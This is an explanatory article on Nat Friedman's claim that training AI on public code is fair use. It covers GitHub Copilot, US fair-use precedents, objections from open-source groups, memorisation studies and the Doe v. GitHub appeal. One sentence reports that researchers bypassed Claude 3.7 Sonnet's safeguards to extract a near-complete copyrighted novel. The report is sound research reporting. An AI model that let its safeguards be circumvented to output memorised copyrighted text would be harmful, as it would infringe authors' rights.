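# Nat Friedman's claim that training AI on public data is fair use

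## What Friedman said in 2021 and the case for it

In June 2021 Nat Friedman, then chief executive of the code-hosting company GitHub, wrote that "training ML [machine learning] systems on public data is fair use". Fair use is the rule in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's permission. GitHub had just launched Copilot, an AI assistant that writes code, and its model had learned from code that other programmers had published on GitHub. Many open-source developers, who give their code away on conditions, disputed Friedman's statement. Some later sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI, which built the model.

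GitHub announced Copilot on 29 June 2021, and Friedman joined a discussion of it on the programmers' forum Hacker News, posting as natfriedman. He wrote that, "in general", training on public data is fair use and "the output belongs to the operator, just like with a compiler". He linked to a paper that OpenAI had submitted to the US patent office, and added that he expected intellectual property and AI to become "an interesting policy discussion". According to The Verge (2021), he also defended GitHub's legal position on Twitter.

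Friedman's comment contains two independent claims. One is about the training OpenAI and GitHub did before anyone used Copilot, and the other is about who owns the code Copilot produces.

Friedman's career began in free software. In 1999 he co-founded Ximian, which built applications for GNOME, a free desktop for Linux. After Novell bought the company, he ran Novell's open-source strategy until 2010. He then co-founded Xamarin, whose tools grew out of a free reimplementation of Microsoft's .NET. Microsoft bought Xamarin in 2016 and put Friedman in charge of GitHub in 2018. He stepped down in November 2021, invested in AI companies, and joined Meta in June 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that a reorganisation that August put him in charge of product and applied research at Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang.

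Friedman was still the lab's head of product in September 2026, when he said that OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, had strongly inspired Meta's assistant Muse, though Meta had built Muse from scratch. Sizov (2026) reported the remark in *Мета визнає, що схожість Muse та OpenClaw не є випадковістю*. It was about product design and did not address training data.

### Copilot and the code behind it

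The first version of Copilot was an extension to Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code. It sent the programmer's code and comments to GitHub's servers, where OpenAI's model Codex produced a suggestion that the programmer could accept by pressing Tab. In *Is GitHub Copilot a blessing, or a curse?* (2021), Jeremy Howard typed a function's name and a short description saying it should write text to a file, and Copilot supplied the whole body of the function. In its launch announcement, excerpted in Michael Tsai's *GitHub Copilot* (2021), GitHub promised suggestions of "whole lines or entire functions" and named Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Ruby and Go as the languages Copilot handled best.

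Codex descended from GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model, as Hackaday's *GitHub Copilot and the unfulfilled promises of an artificial intelligence future* (2021) noted. Engineers train such a model by having it repeatedly predict what comes next in text that people have written. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the next ones slightly closer to the original text. The finished model consists of those numbers and contains no folder of source files, although it can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data.

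Copyright becomes an issue as soon as a developer collects and stores training examples, before the model makes any predictions. Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey (2021) explain in *Fair Learning*, a law review article that appeared shortly before Copilot, that copyright attaches automatically to almost anything longer than a sentence, without registration, and lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. Nearly every training set therefore consists of copyrighted works. A developer who keeps the copies inside the company can still infringe, because intermediate copying is still copying. A developer who in good faith licenses a database from someone who had no right to license it is also liable.

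"Public" in Friedman's sentence meant that anyone could access the material, whether or not it was in the public domain (owned by nobody). Tsai's *GitHub Copilot and Copyright* (2021) relays one developer's report that GitHub's support staff had confirmed using all public code on the site, whatever its licence. GitHub also disclosed that the training data contained the text of the GNU General Public License (GPL) more than 700,000 times. Bradley Kuhn's *If software is my copilot, who programmed my software?* treats this figure as effectively confirming that GPL code was in the training set. The figure counts copies of the licence, not projects, but it is hard to see how so many copies could have been included without the code they cover.

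Open-source licences let everyone use, change and redistribute code, but their conditions differ. Permissive licences, such as the MIT and BSD licences, require little more than keeping the author's copyright notice and the licence text with the code, so a company may use such code in a product whose source it keeps secret. Copyleft licences require more. Under the GPL, anyone who distributes a program derived from the code must offer the source of the whole derived program on the same terms. Discussion of Copilot often centred on the GPL. In *It's not just the GPL or protective licenses*, David A. Wheeler (2021) thought this focus misguided because practically all open-source licences require attribution. Some code on GitHub has no licence, which means its authors have given no general permission to reuse it.

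If training is fair use, these conditions do not bind the company that does it, because a licence sets conditions on a permission that the company does not need. The training claim therefore helped GitHub far more than any reading of the licences could have, because it made both copyleft and permissive licences irrelevant to training.

### Fair use and its four factors

Fair use is a defence. The copyright owner sues and shows copying, and the defendant then has to justify it. The US Copyright Act lists four factors for the court to weigh:

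- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
- the nature of the copyrighted work, with factual and functional works getting weaker protection than novels or songs;
- how much of the work the defendant took, and how important that part was;
- the effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

When courts assess the purpose of a use, they mainly ask whether it is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose or adds a new character and does not merely replace the original. They weigh the fair use factors together without a formula. Each decision concerns one defendant's use of particular works and depends on the evidence in that case, so the same technique may be fair use for one company and infringement for another.

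The fair use doctrine therefore cannot support a blanket claim that "training on public data is fair use", at least until courts have decided enough similar cases to make a pattern. Friedman's "in general" allowed for some exceptions. GitHub's own page about Copilot, which The Verge quoted, said instead that such training was "considered fair use across the machine learning community". That may well have been an accurate account of what engineers believed, but courts decide the question, and in the summer of 2021 no US court had ruled on it. Lemley and Casey told The Verge as much, although they favoured GitHub's side of the argument.

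### The argument for the training claim

The paper Friedman linked was OpenAI's response to the patent office's October 2019 request for comments on AI and intellectual property. OpenAI argued that training is fair use under existing law, mainly because of its purpose. People write books and web pages for other people to read, whereas an AI developer copies them so that a model can learn the patterns of human language. The public never sees the copies, and according to OpenAI, a well-built system does not usually reproduce any substantial part of a work it was trained on, so the copying takes no readers away from the author.

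This was advocacy by OpenAI, which later trained Codex. OpenAI was also less confident than Friedman's use of the document implies. It told the patent office that legal uncertainty was imposing substantial costs on AI developers and asked for an authoritative resolution, which suggests it did not consider the question settled.

The best precedent was *Authors Guild v. Google*, which the federal appeals court in New York decided in 2015. Google had scanned more than 20 million books, most of them without permission, to make their contents searchable. Users could find which books contained a phrase and read a few short snippets around it. The court held that this was fair use because search served a different purpose from reading, Google had to copy entire books for the search to work, and the snippets were too short and scattered to replace a purchase. The Supreme Court declined to hear the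 authors' appeal in 2016.

That ruling is valuable to AI developers for how it treats the third factor, the amount copied. The court allowed Google, a commercial company, to copy entire books because its new purpose required it and the public received only fragments. AI training also copies whole works, which would otherwise seem to defeat a fair use claim under that factor. Casey told The Verge that there was no controversy about putting copyrighted material into a database for a machine to read, but that the law on "what a machine then outputs" was "still blurry". Google's tool directed readers to existing books, while Copilot produces code, the same kind of material it learned from. A programmer who accepts its suggestion may have no further reason to look for the library from which the model learned to write it.

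A second authority is the Supreme Court's decision in *Google v. Oracle*, issued in April 2021, less than three months before Copilot appeared. The Court held, six to two, that Google had made fair use of about 11,500 lines of code from the Java programming platform when it built Android. The majority stressed that computer programs, unlike most books and films, almost always serve a function. It also gave weight to the fact that the copying let programmers use their existing skills on a new kind of device. Both points support the argument for Copilot, because its makers could say that they too had used functional works to give programmers a new tool.

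*Google v. Oracle* helps GitHub on the nature of software, but its facts fit less well, and it helps rather little on the amount taken. The lines that Google copied were declarations, which name a function and specify how other programs call it. The majority placed declarations further from the core of copyright than most other code. The copied lines made up 0.4 per cent of the Java material at issue, and Google wrote its own code to carry out the functions. The training set for Codex contained whole programs, including the kind of working code that Google wrote for itself.

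*Fair Learning* offers the fullest theory. Lemley and Casey argue that copyright protects expression, meaning the particular way an author puts something, but not ideas, facts or functions. A developer who trains a system to recognise stop signs copies photographs of them, but has no interest in the photographer's lighting or composition. Likewise, a language model needs sentences to learn how people string words together. In their view, a court weighing the purpose of the use and the nature of the work should ask, under both factors, whether the defendant wanted the author's expression or only the unprotected material it contains. If the defendant wanted only the unprotected material, the use should normally be fair. On this view, a model that has read ten thousand file-writing functions has learned how to write a file in Python, which is knowledge that copyright does not protect.

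Lemley and Casey also argue that licensing would be impractical. A training set may hold millions of works with thousands of owners, and no developer could negotiate with them all, so enforcing copyright would stop the training without getting the owners paid. They expect wide access to training data to make AI systems better, safer and fairer, partly because outsiders can inspect open databases for bias.

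The practical argument is weaker for open-source code than for photographs or books. Open-source authors have already given everyone permission to use their code, usually on the condition that a notice stays with it. GitHub had difficulty keeping that notice attached because training blends many programs into one set of numbers, and the resulting suggestions carry no label showing which programs they draw on. A defender of GitHub can argue that the requirement should be excused because nobody could comply with it. Critics can reply that GitHub and OpenAI chose a method that made compliance impossible.

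Lemley and Casey limit their own theory. They think fair use "can—and should" become much harder to establish when a developer trains a system in order to copy expression, for instance to write a song in the style of Ariana Grande. They also expected judges to be less sympathetic to fair use claims than they were. For 25 years courts had asked whether a use transforms the work, but a machine learning system rarely transforms the database it learns from, and it takes the whole database, often for profit. They expected the defendants to tend to be giant multinationals and the plaintiffs to be small and likeable, some of them afraid that the system would one day take their jobs. This closely fits the dispute over Copilot, between Microsoft and volunteer programmers.

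In 2021, Friedman stated the training claim as though it were the law. It was a respectable legal argument with one strong appeals court precedent behind it, but US courts did not rule on the training of generative models until 2025.

### The ownership claim and the compiler

A compiler translates the source code people write into instructions a processor can run. Companies that build their products with Microsoft's compiler do not owe Microsoft a share of them. Friedman compared Copilot to a compiler, as a tool whose maker has no claim on what customers produce with it.

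The comparison works for compilers because the output derives from the input, and the operator usually has the rights to the input. Sometimes, though, the operator compiles code that belongs to others, such as the Linux kernel, which is licensed under the GPL. Anyone can download the source and compile it, but the resulting file is still Linux, and whoever distributes it must still offer the source under the GPL. Running the compiler gives the operator no new rights, as one reply to Friedman on Hacker News pointed out.

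A compiler's output can include code written by the compiler's makers. GCC, the GNU project's free compiler, inserts small support routines into many of the programs it builds, and those routines are under the GPL. The Free Software Foundation, which holds the rights, publishes a written exception that lets users license the resulting programs as they please. Without that exception, Friedman's claim that "the output belongs to the operator" would have been doubtful even for an ordinary compiler.

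Copilot bases its suggestions on the file the programmer is editing and on a model that OpenAI trained on other people's code. In its launch material, as quoted by Slashdot (2021), GitHub called Copilot "a code synthesizer, not a search engine" and described the vast majority of its suggestions as "uniquely generated". The comparison with a compiler is fair enough for those suggestions. But GitHub acknowledged that Copilot could also repeat a substantial passage of somebody's program. Such a suggestion is closer to the compiled kernel, and the original author still has rights in it. A finding that training was fair use would not change this, because training and distributing the output are separate acts of copying.

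Friedman may have meant only that GitHub itself would claim no ownership of what its users generated. One Hacker News user understood the comparison this way, noting that Microsoft does not come to own a project because somebody wrote it in Visual Studio. On this reading, the sentence is a useful assurance to customers and hardly controversial. But it doesn't answer the open-source developers' question, because GitHub can give up only its own claim to a piece of code, not theirs.

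Even with the assurance, it is unclear how much of the code a programmer would own. US copyright requires a human author, and in 2022 the Copyright Office's review board refused to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture whose owner credited it entirely to a machine. A programmer who selects and edits Copilot's suggestions has a stronger claim to copyright, though perhaps not in a function accepted unchanged.

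GitHub's advice to users was more cautious than its chief executive's comparison with a compiler. *Is GitHub Copilot in legal trouble?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes guidance that programmers should take the same precautions with Copilot's code as with any other code they had not written themselves, including "IP scanning", a check for material that belongs to someone else. Programmers do not normally run this check on code compiled from their own source.

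## Why open-source developers objected, and who answered them

The first objections came in the replies to Friedman's comment on Hacker News. Developers there and elsewhere argued that no court had ruled on training, that public code comes with conditions, that GitHub had taken from a commons without asking or giving credit, and that Microsoft would not accept the same rule for its own source code. Some of these arguments concern copyright and others concern fairness, so a reply to one may not address the others.

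### The four objections

Replying to natfriedman, a user called joepie91_ doubted the training claim and asked whether there was "any actual precedent" for it. Another user, dylannorthrup, went through the fair use factors, arguing that Copilot would be a commercial product, that its makers had used whole works, and that customers might stop paying the programmers whose work it could recreate. The last point misapplies the fourth factor, which concerns the market for the copied work, not demand for its author's labour. The complaint about precedent was accurate, but it shows only that Friedman was too confident, not that training infringes. It would also weaken if courts began to rule in favour of AI developers.

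A user called abn120 objected to the phrase "public data", arguing that sports results are public data, whereas OpenAI had trained Codex on works that often took people years to write. David Celis, a web developer who had once worked at GitHub, learned that Copilot had put a link to his profile in an "About Me" page for an invented person. He told The Verge that he publishes under a licence requiring attribution for derivative works and considers Copilot's code "absolutely derivative work". His objection cannot defeat the training claim by itself, because fair use does not depend on a licence, but it counts for more against the ownership claim. Rian Hunter, quoted in *GitHub Copilot and Copyright*, complained that Copilot puts code derived from copyrighted sources into customers' programs without telling them the original licence, which they need to know in order to comply with it.

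Some developers objected that GitHub had broken the understanding on which people give away open-source work. joepie91_ wrote that GitHub had trained a proprietary system on billions of lines of code without first consulting the people who wrote them, and without attribution. GitHub's role as the host of their code made this worse. abn120 called Friedman's first statement offensive to thousands of developers "who trusted GitHub with their creations".

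A user began the argument about Microsoft's own code by asking whether Friedman's rule would let anyone train a model on leaked Windows source. Jake Williams, a security specialist, made a more careful version of the argument on Twitter. *GitHub's new AI tool doesn't violate copyrights, says expert* reports that he offered to give $50,000 to charity if Microsoft released a Copilot trained only on the Windows kernel source. The user dylannorthrup reminded Friedman that during his time at Ximian, programmers could not look at Microsoft's .NET code because of its restrictive licence, even though anyone could view it.

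Microsoft could easily answer the question about the leak. Windows source code is secret, so a rule about public data does not cover it, and a company may keep its code secret whatever it thinks about copyright. Williams's challenge is harder to dismiss. Microsoft owns Windows and needs no fair use defence to train on it, so the main reason for caution would be that Copilot might reveal the code. That risk should have seemed small if Microsoft believed that Copilot hardly ever repeats its training data. But Williams's challenge concerns how far Microsoft trusted its own account of Copilot's output, and it has little bearing on whether training is fair use.

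### The Software Freedom Conservancy's case

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a US charity that supports free software projects and enforces the GPL, developed these complaints into a sustained argument. Bradley Kuhn, its policy fellow, wrote most of *If software is my copilot, who programmed my software?* between June and August 2021, and the Conservancy published it in February 2022. Kuhn does not oppose AI that writes code. He imagines a system whose models, training data and output are all available to everyone under copyleft terms, and he objects that Microsoft offered Copilot on very different terms.

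GitHub refused to release even a list of the repositories it had used, so Kuhn inferred from the many copies of the GPL in the training data that copylefted code was included. In June 2021 the Conservancy privately asked Friedman and other representatives of GitHub and Microsoft for legal authority supporting both of his statements. According to Kuhn, they gave none and repeated that the model held no copies of the software and that users could license the output as they wished. The Conservancy also asked why Microsoft had not trained Copilot on its own large programs, such as Office. The companies promised an answer, but Kuhn was still waiting when the essay came out.

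Kuhn argued that Friedman's statement settled nothing. The only US case he found that came close to the question was *Authors Guild v. Google*, which does not bind courts everywhere that Microsoft operates and which concerned a search tool. The equivalent for code would be a tool that leads programmers to a useful repository, where they can read the licence and follow it. Copilot gives them code without the repository. This is a good distinction, but Kuhn went too far in treating *Authors Guild v. Google* as the only major authority and did not discuss *Google v. Oracle*.

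Kuhn also insisted that, because fair use is a defence, Microsoft and GitHub had to show why training on copylefted code was fair, and their critics did not have to prove otherwise. He advised copyleft activists to keep their counter-arguments to themselves, because only a court could decide the matter.

Kuhn also argued that the model is probably a "work based on" the GPL programs it was trained on, which is the phrase GPL version 2 uses for what its conditions cover. He took GitHub's defence as evidence, reasoning that the company would have no need to mention fair use if the model infringed nothing. The inference is weak, because training requires copying the code whatever the finished model turns out to be, and GitHub needed a defence for those copies. Even if Kuhn is right about the model, GitHub might have few obligations under the ordinary GPL, because the duty to offer source code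 arises when someone distributes a program, and Copilot's model stayed on the company's servers.

Kuhn's criticism of the ownership claim is stronger. He wrote that "the output belongs to the operator" gives customers false confidence, because it does not commit GitHub to protecting them if a copyright owner sues. He expected the danger to grow as Copilot improved, since a tool that offers more complete solutions is more likely to offer somebody's copylefted program. He recommended that anyone who wanted to avoid infringing not use Copilot.

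In June 2022 GitHub turned Copilot into a paid product, and the Conservancy called on developers to leave the site. In *Give Up GitHub*, Kuhn and Gingerich (2022) published the three questions they had been asking the companies for a year. Two were the earlier questions about case law and Microsoft's own code, and the third was which licences and which repositories or copyright holders were in the training set. GitHub eventually confirmed that it had not answered the questions, explaining that a broader conversation "seemed unlikely to alter" the Conservancy's stance. Kuhn and Gingerich concluded that the companies had no defensible legal analysis. That does not follow, because a company expecting a lawsuit has good reason to keep its lawyers' advice private.

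The Conservancy stopped using GitHub and said it would accept new member projects only if they had a long-term plan to leave GitHub, but it did not force existing members to move. Some developers thought the campaign misplaced, and WP Tavern's *Software Freedom Conservancy Calls for GitHub Boycott* reported a common view that GitHub had merely let an AI read open-source code and learn from it. When two anonymous developers sued over Copilot that November, the Conservancy's *On the filing of the Class Action Law Suit over GitHub's Copilot* (2022) raised concerns that such a case could produce harmful interpretations of copyleft.

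### The Free Software Foundation's papers

The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, condemned Copilot before it considered the copyright question. Robertson (2021), in *FSF-funded call for white papers on philosophical and legal questions around Copilot*, called the product "unacceptable and unjust" because it required proprietary Microsoft software and did the user's computing on someone else's server, objections unrelated to training. On whether training was fair use, the Foundation said it had no simple answer and offered $500 for each paper it published. It also asked whether a trained model is a compiled version of its training data, and whether training on code under the AGPL, a version of the GPL that covers online services, infringes that licence.

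In February 2022 the Free Software Foundation, the leading organisation of the copyleft movement, published five papers it had paid for, with arguments on both sides, and endorsed none of them. One was Kuhn's essay. In another, John and Daniel Rothchild concluded that Copilot probably does not infringe copyright.

### Reda's reply

The best-known reply to the objectors came from within the open culture movement. Felix Reda, a former Member of the European Parliament who had campaigned for copyright reform, published it in July 2021 under the name Julia Reda. Reda (2021) found it astonishing that free software advocates were calling for the broadest possible reading of copyright. Copyleft uses copyright to keep software open, but most owners use copyright to keep others out. Extending copyright would strengthen both uses, and restrictive licences far outnumber copyleft ones.

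Reda considered training separately from output. He argued that reading a book in a shop doesn't infringe copyright, and that copyright applies to machine reading only because computers must copy whatever they process. If every technical copy needed permission, people with digital hearing aids would need a licence to listen to music. European law has allowed transient copies since 2001. Since 2019 it has also allowed the permanent copies that automated analysis requires, though copyright owners can opt out of commercial uses in a machine-readable form, such as a robots.txt file. Reda concluded that copying GPL code for training is legal in Europe and that US law had been clear since the Google Books case.

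He argued that the short snippets Copilot reproduces in its output are usually too trivial for copyright to protect, such as the statement "i = i+1". He also argued that only humans can create works in the legal sense, so machine-generated code is neither a work nor a derivative work and belongs to the public domain. If copyright covered machine output, he reasoned, a record label could train an AI on its catalogue, generate every imaginable tune and stop other people from using them.

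The steps in Reda's argument vary in strength. Reda overstated how clear US law was. The European opt-out is of limited use to developers who host code on GitHub, because they don't control the site's robots.txt. The argument about derivative works is the weakest, because whether anyone owns an output is a separate question from whether it copies something. A photocopier creates no work of its own, but a photocopy of a novel can still infringe copyright. Several commenters on Reda's page made this point by citing a famous function from the game Quake III that Copilot had reproduced. One asked what would stop someone from training a model until it replayed the Beatles catalogue.

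His warning about stronger copyright does not depend on those steps. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, has since similarly argued that broad licensing requirements would entrench the largest technology companies and shut out small developers. This argument is persuasive where copyright owners want payment, but most open-source authors are asking for credit or shared source code.

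Kuhn's essay contains an answer to Reda, although it does not name him. Kuhn wrote that most copyleft activists would also prefer weaker copyright for everyone, but that companies such as Microsoft will go on enforcing theirs. If only free software projects give up their claims, the companies keep the benefit and concede nothing. A commenter on Reda's page added that copyleft works against trade secrecy, because it makes companies publish source code they would otherwise hide. Reda and Kuhn disagreed largely about tactics. Reda feared the precedent a victory over Copilot would set, while Kuhn feared losing the only means of compelling companies to share.

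### Law and fairness

A developer known as @eevee, one of Copilot's angriest critics, accepted much of what Reda said about the law. In a comment on his article, @eevee wrote that they were not asking for more copyright and would prefer machine learning to be fair use. They considered it "almost immaterial" whether GitHub had infringed their rights, since they were hardly going to sue Microsoft. They objected that GitHub had taken code whose licences were meant to prevent commercial and proprietary exploitation, put it in a blender and sold the result. This exaggerates what the licences do, because all open-source licences permit commercial use and the permissive ones also permit proprietary use, but it fairly describes what many copyleft authors wanted.

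Reda did not try to answer this complaint, arguing only that GitHub's conduct was lawful and allowing that people might find it ethically reprehensible. Lemley addressed the complaint, telling The Verge that he hoped people would be happy to have their code used for training because "we're all better off if we have better-trained AIs". His argument would be more persuasive if everyone had received the model. Commenters on several sites said they would have welcomed Copilot if GitHub had opened its code, its model and its training data.

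A court ruling for GitHub would therefore not resolve the ethical objection. Crediting authors or releasing the model could largely resolve it without any change to copyright law.

### What developers did

Some developers tried to rewrite their licences. Gavin Howard, a programmer whose paper the Foundation had turned down, described drafting licences to "poison the well" for machine learning in *My Whitepaper About GitHub Copilot* (2021). In 2026 the reminder program Remind carried a notice forbidding AI training on its code unless all the model's output came under GPL version 2. In *Is it free software?* (2026), on the news site LWN, rfontana questioned whether software with such a notice still counts as free. If training is fair use, such a notice would not be able to forbid it.

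Other projects left GitHub, often for Codeberg, a non-profit host in Berlin. Many mentioned Copilot when explaining why, but they seldom mentioned training. The programming language Zig moved in November 2025, and Zig Software Foundation's *Migrating from GitHub to Codeberg* (2025) chiefly blamed declining engineering quality. The foundation's president also hoped for fewer breaches of Zig's ban on AI contributions. TechFinitive's *Goodbye GitHub* reported that he attributed the breaches partly to GitHub's promotion of Copilot. Gentoo, a version of Linux, opened its Codeberg repositories in 2026, mainly because GitHub kept trying to force Copilot on Gentoo's projects, according to heise online's *Too much Copilot*. Kordex's *Moving to Codeberg* is closer to the original dispute, citing both the copied Quake function and the Conservancy's campaign.

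Codeberg's membership doubled between January and late 2025, according to *Zig quits GitHub, gripes about Microsoft's AI obsession*, daily.dev's summary of another outlet's report. Codeberg is still tiny compared with GitHub, which has well over 100 million users. *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026) reported that Codeberg's members voted 358 to 144 in July 2026 to bar projects written mostly by generative AI. Turnout was around half, which implies roughly a thousand active members. They also approved a promise that Codeberg would never train generative AI on the code it hosts.

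The programmer Armin Ronacher, who had publicised the Quake example in 2021 while opposing stronger copyright, thought the ban was a mistake. In *Codeberg Divides*, Ronacher (2026) wrote that he could not reliably say how much of his own recent code an AI had written, so a rule about "mostly" generated projects would be hard to enforce. He regretted how deeply AI tools had split the community.

Software Freedom Conservancy has softened its advice on using AI tools without conceding the legal point. In 2022, Kuhn told users to avoid Copilot if they feared infringement. In June 2026, the Conservancy's *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* described what licences require after training as a question that "remains undecided". The Conservancy urged projects to support people who refuse AI, but it accepted proprietary AI tools as a "strategic compromise"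 where they greatly speed up work on free software. By November 2026, Gingerich (2026) had described in *My Keynote at SeaGL and LLM-gen-AI-assisted Reverse Engineering* how developers used AI to work out a network switch's file format so that owners could install free software on it. The campaign against GitHub continues, and in July Kuhn added the company's opposition to a California AI transparency bill to his reasons for leaving GitHub.

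In March 2026 the Free Software Foundation issued a statement, quoted in Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*, about Anthropic's use of a book whose copyright the Foundation holds. The Foundation urged Anthropic to give users the complete model, together with the training data, settings and source code. It did not ask for a fee, because the book's licence already lets anyone use it for any purpose without payment.

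## Copied code and the lawsuit Doe v. GitHub

Friedman's second claim, that Copilot's output belongs to the operator, can hold only for code that Copilot has not copied from somebody else. GitHub measured this copying before the launch. In *GitHub Copilot: Parrot or Crow?* (2021), the GitHub researcher Albert Ziegler searched 453,780 Python suggestions from an internal trial with GitHub employees for what he called recitations, passages that Copilot repeated from its training data.

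Ziegler's software compared each suggestion with the training code, ignoring spaces and line breaks, and found 473 that shared a long run of words and symbols with it. That is about 0.1 per cent of the suggestions, the figure GitHub gave the public. He then went through the 473 by hand and set aside near-duplicates of other cases, repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, and code that almost anyone would write the same way. That left 41 recitations, or about one for every ten weeks a programmer used Copilot. Most repeated "code that everybody quotes", often at the top of a nearly empty file, where Copilot had little context.

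The study probably undercounts copying in the legal sense, because renaming one variable breaks a word-for-word match but copyright can still protect the renamed passage. The sample also covered only one programming language and one company's staff. Even a rate of one copy per thousand suggestions produces a great many copies across a million users.

GitHub later said that about 1 per cent of suggestions may contain a match longer than roughly 150 characters, a higher figure that the plaintiffs quote in *Appellants' Opening Brief* (2025). Since 150 characters is only a few lines of code, the figure may be higher because of a lower threshold rather than more copying.

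The best-known example appeared days after the launch, when Armin Ronacher posted a recording of Copilot reproducing a function from the 1999 game Quake III. The function quickly estimates one divided by the square root of a number, and programmers know it for an unexplained constant and a comment containing a swear word. Copilot reproduced the code and the comment, then added a licence notice other than the GPL, which covers the game's source. The example is poor evidence of how often Copilot copies, because people have pasted this function into many projects. But it shows that a user could receive copylefted code with the wrong licence attached.

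Repetition of this kind makes memorisation more likely. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), found that models reproduce more of their training data as they grow larger, as a passage occurs more often in the data, and as the prompt gets longer. The plaintiffs cite the study's prediction that memorisation will worsen with scale but leave out its qualification, "at least without active mitigations".

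Copilot has also changed models since 2021, and by mid-2024 it ran on GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Court ruling suggests AI systems may be in the clear*. A broader test from 2025, *LiCoEval* by Weiwei Xu and colleagues, covered 14 popular models and counted only output so similar to existing open-source code that independent creation was implausible. Such output made up 0.88 to 2.01 per cent of the total for even the best models. Most models failed to give the correct licence, especially for copyleft code.

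Models can reproduce much more memorised text when someone deliberately tries to extract it. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and recovered nearly all of a Harry Potter novel. This is evidence of what a model can store, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary user will receive a copy.

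### The filter and Microsoft's promise

In 2022 GitHub gave users a filter for "suggestions matching public code". It checks each suggestion against public code on GitHub. If the user blocks matches, the filter hides any suggestion with a match of about 150 characters or more. Users who allow matches can see a link to the matching code and any licence GitHub has identified for it. The plaintiffs treat this choice as an admission that GitHub can detect verbatim copies and still lets customers receive them. GitHub could answer that programmers can legitimately use much of the matching code if they can find the licence and follow it.

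The filter does not stop copies with small changes. Tim Davis, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University whose experience the plaintiffs also cite, reported in October 2022 that Copilot had produced large chunks of his sparse-matrix code with the filter on. A Copilot developer replied that the output was similar but different. The differences may explain why the filter missed the output, but they do not settle whether it infringed Davis's copyright.

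In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued by copyright owners over the output of its Copilot products, and to pay any judgment or settlement. The promise applies only if the customer used the product's built-in filters and was not trying to infringe. It partly addresses Bradley Kuhn's complaint that GitHub's assurance about ownership protected nobody. Microsoft takes on the cost of a lawsuit, but the original author still owns the copied passage.

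### What the programmers sued over

In November 2022, anonymous developers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in federal court in northern California. The case eventually had five named plaintiffs, who sought to represent other programmers with code on GitHub. Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v GitHub* lists the claims that failed early, including fraud, unfair competition, negligence and breach of a California privacy law. The plaintiffs also sued for breach of their open-source licences and of GitHub's terms of service, which they said included a promise not to sell users' code.

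The plaintiffs relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 and never sued for ordinary copyright infringement. OpenAI (2025) objected in its appeal brief that they had brought the claim "in the absence of any alleged copyright infringement claim at all". Section 1202(b) protects copyright management information (CMI), which is the title, the names of the author and owner, and the terms of use that accompany a work, and so includes an open-source notice at the top of a file.

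Section 1202(b) forbids intentionally removing or altering CMI without permission, or distributing copies of a work knowing that someone has removed the CMI. The defendant must also know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that doing so will help or conceal an infringement.

The claim suited open-source developers. It concerns missing credit, which many of them were complaining about. US authors must register a work before suing for infringement, but this claim does not require registration, and few open-source authors register anything. The damages are also large, at $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. The original complaint put the minimum damages at $9 billion, assuming that each of 1.2 million users had received one output that broke the law in three ways. By the time of the appeal, the plaintiffs wanted only an injunction on this claim.

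### Judge Tigar's rulings

Judge Jon Tigar let the main section 1202(b) claim proceed in May 2023. Early versions of Copilot had sometimes reproduced licence notices along with code, and later versions had stopped. According to *Github Copilot Litigation*, a mailing-list post that quotes the ruling, Tigar thought it reasonable to infer that the companies had "intentionally designed the programs to remove CMI". At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true.

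The ruling also quotes GitHub's more innocent explanation, that Copilot now required "a minimum file content" before making a suggestion. Ziegler had found that recitation was most common in nearly empty files, where a licence header would go. If Copilot makes no suggestions there, it will produce fewer headers without deleting any. A function suggested halfway down a file would seldom come with a notice anyway, because programmers put notices at the top.

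The companies then argued that section 1202(b) applies only when someone removes CMI from an identical copy of the work. The plaintiffs' own examples showed Copilot producing their code with trivial variations. In January 2024 Tigar accepted the argument and dismissed the claim, but let the plaintiffs amend it. They added material from Carlini's study on the likelihood of exact copies. Tigar dismissed the claim for good in June 2024, partly because the same study described Copilot as rarely emitting memorised code in "benign situations".

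Other district courts had disagreed about whether the copy must be identical. In September 2024 Tigar therefore sent the issue to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, calling it a "controlling question of law", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Faces Early Appeal in First AI Copyright Suit From Coders* reported. The Ninth Circuit agreed in December to hear the appeal, and the rest of the case stopped during the appeal.

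### The arguments on appeal

The plaintiffs had strong arguments that the copy need not be identical. Section 1202(b) does not contain the word "identical", although other parts of the DMCA do, so Congress knew how to require an identical copy when it wanted to. Someone who removes an author's name from a program and changes one line has still removed the name. If the change were a defence, they wrote, wrongdoers could remove CMI "with impunity" by making a single cosmetic edit. They added that copyright law has never excused plagiarists for making trivial changes.

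By the summer of 2025 the companies no longer defended a strict identicality rule. In *Appellants' Reply Brief* (2025), the plaintiffs quoted OpenAI's concession that the statute "does not require identicality" and argued that this concession should decide the appeal in their favour.

OpenAI's better argument was about the word "remove," which means to take something away from where it was. A programmer who writes new code that closely resembles someone else's, without adding that person's name, has omitted the name rather than removed it, though the new code may still infringe copyright. On this view, identical code is only a useful clue that something was removed, because someone who deletes a copyright notice usually leaves the rest of the file unchanged, whereas new code tends to differ from the old.

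OpenAI also warned that if leaving out a name counted as removing it, nearly every copyright dispute would become a DMCA dispute as well, with separate penalties and no need to register the copyright. The company compared the DMCA's maximum of $25,000 per violation with the maximum of $30,000 per work for ordinary infringement. That comparison leaves out wilful infringement, for which the maximum is $150,000, but the concern is reasonable because one memorised function could produce thousands of violations.

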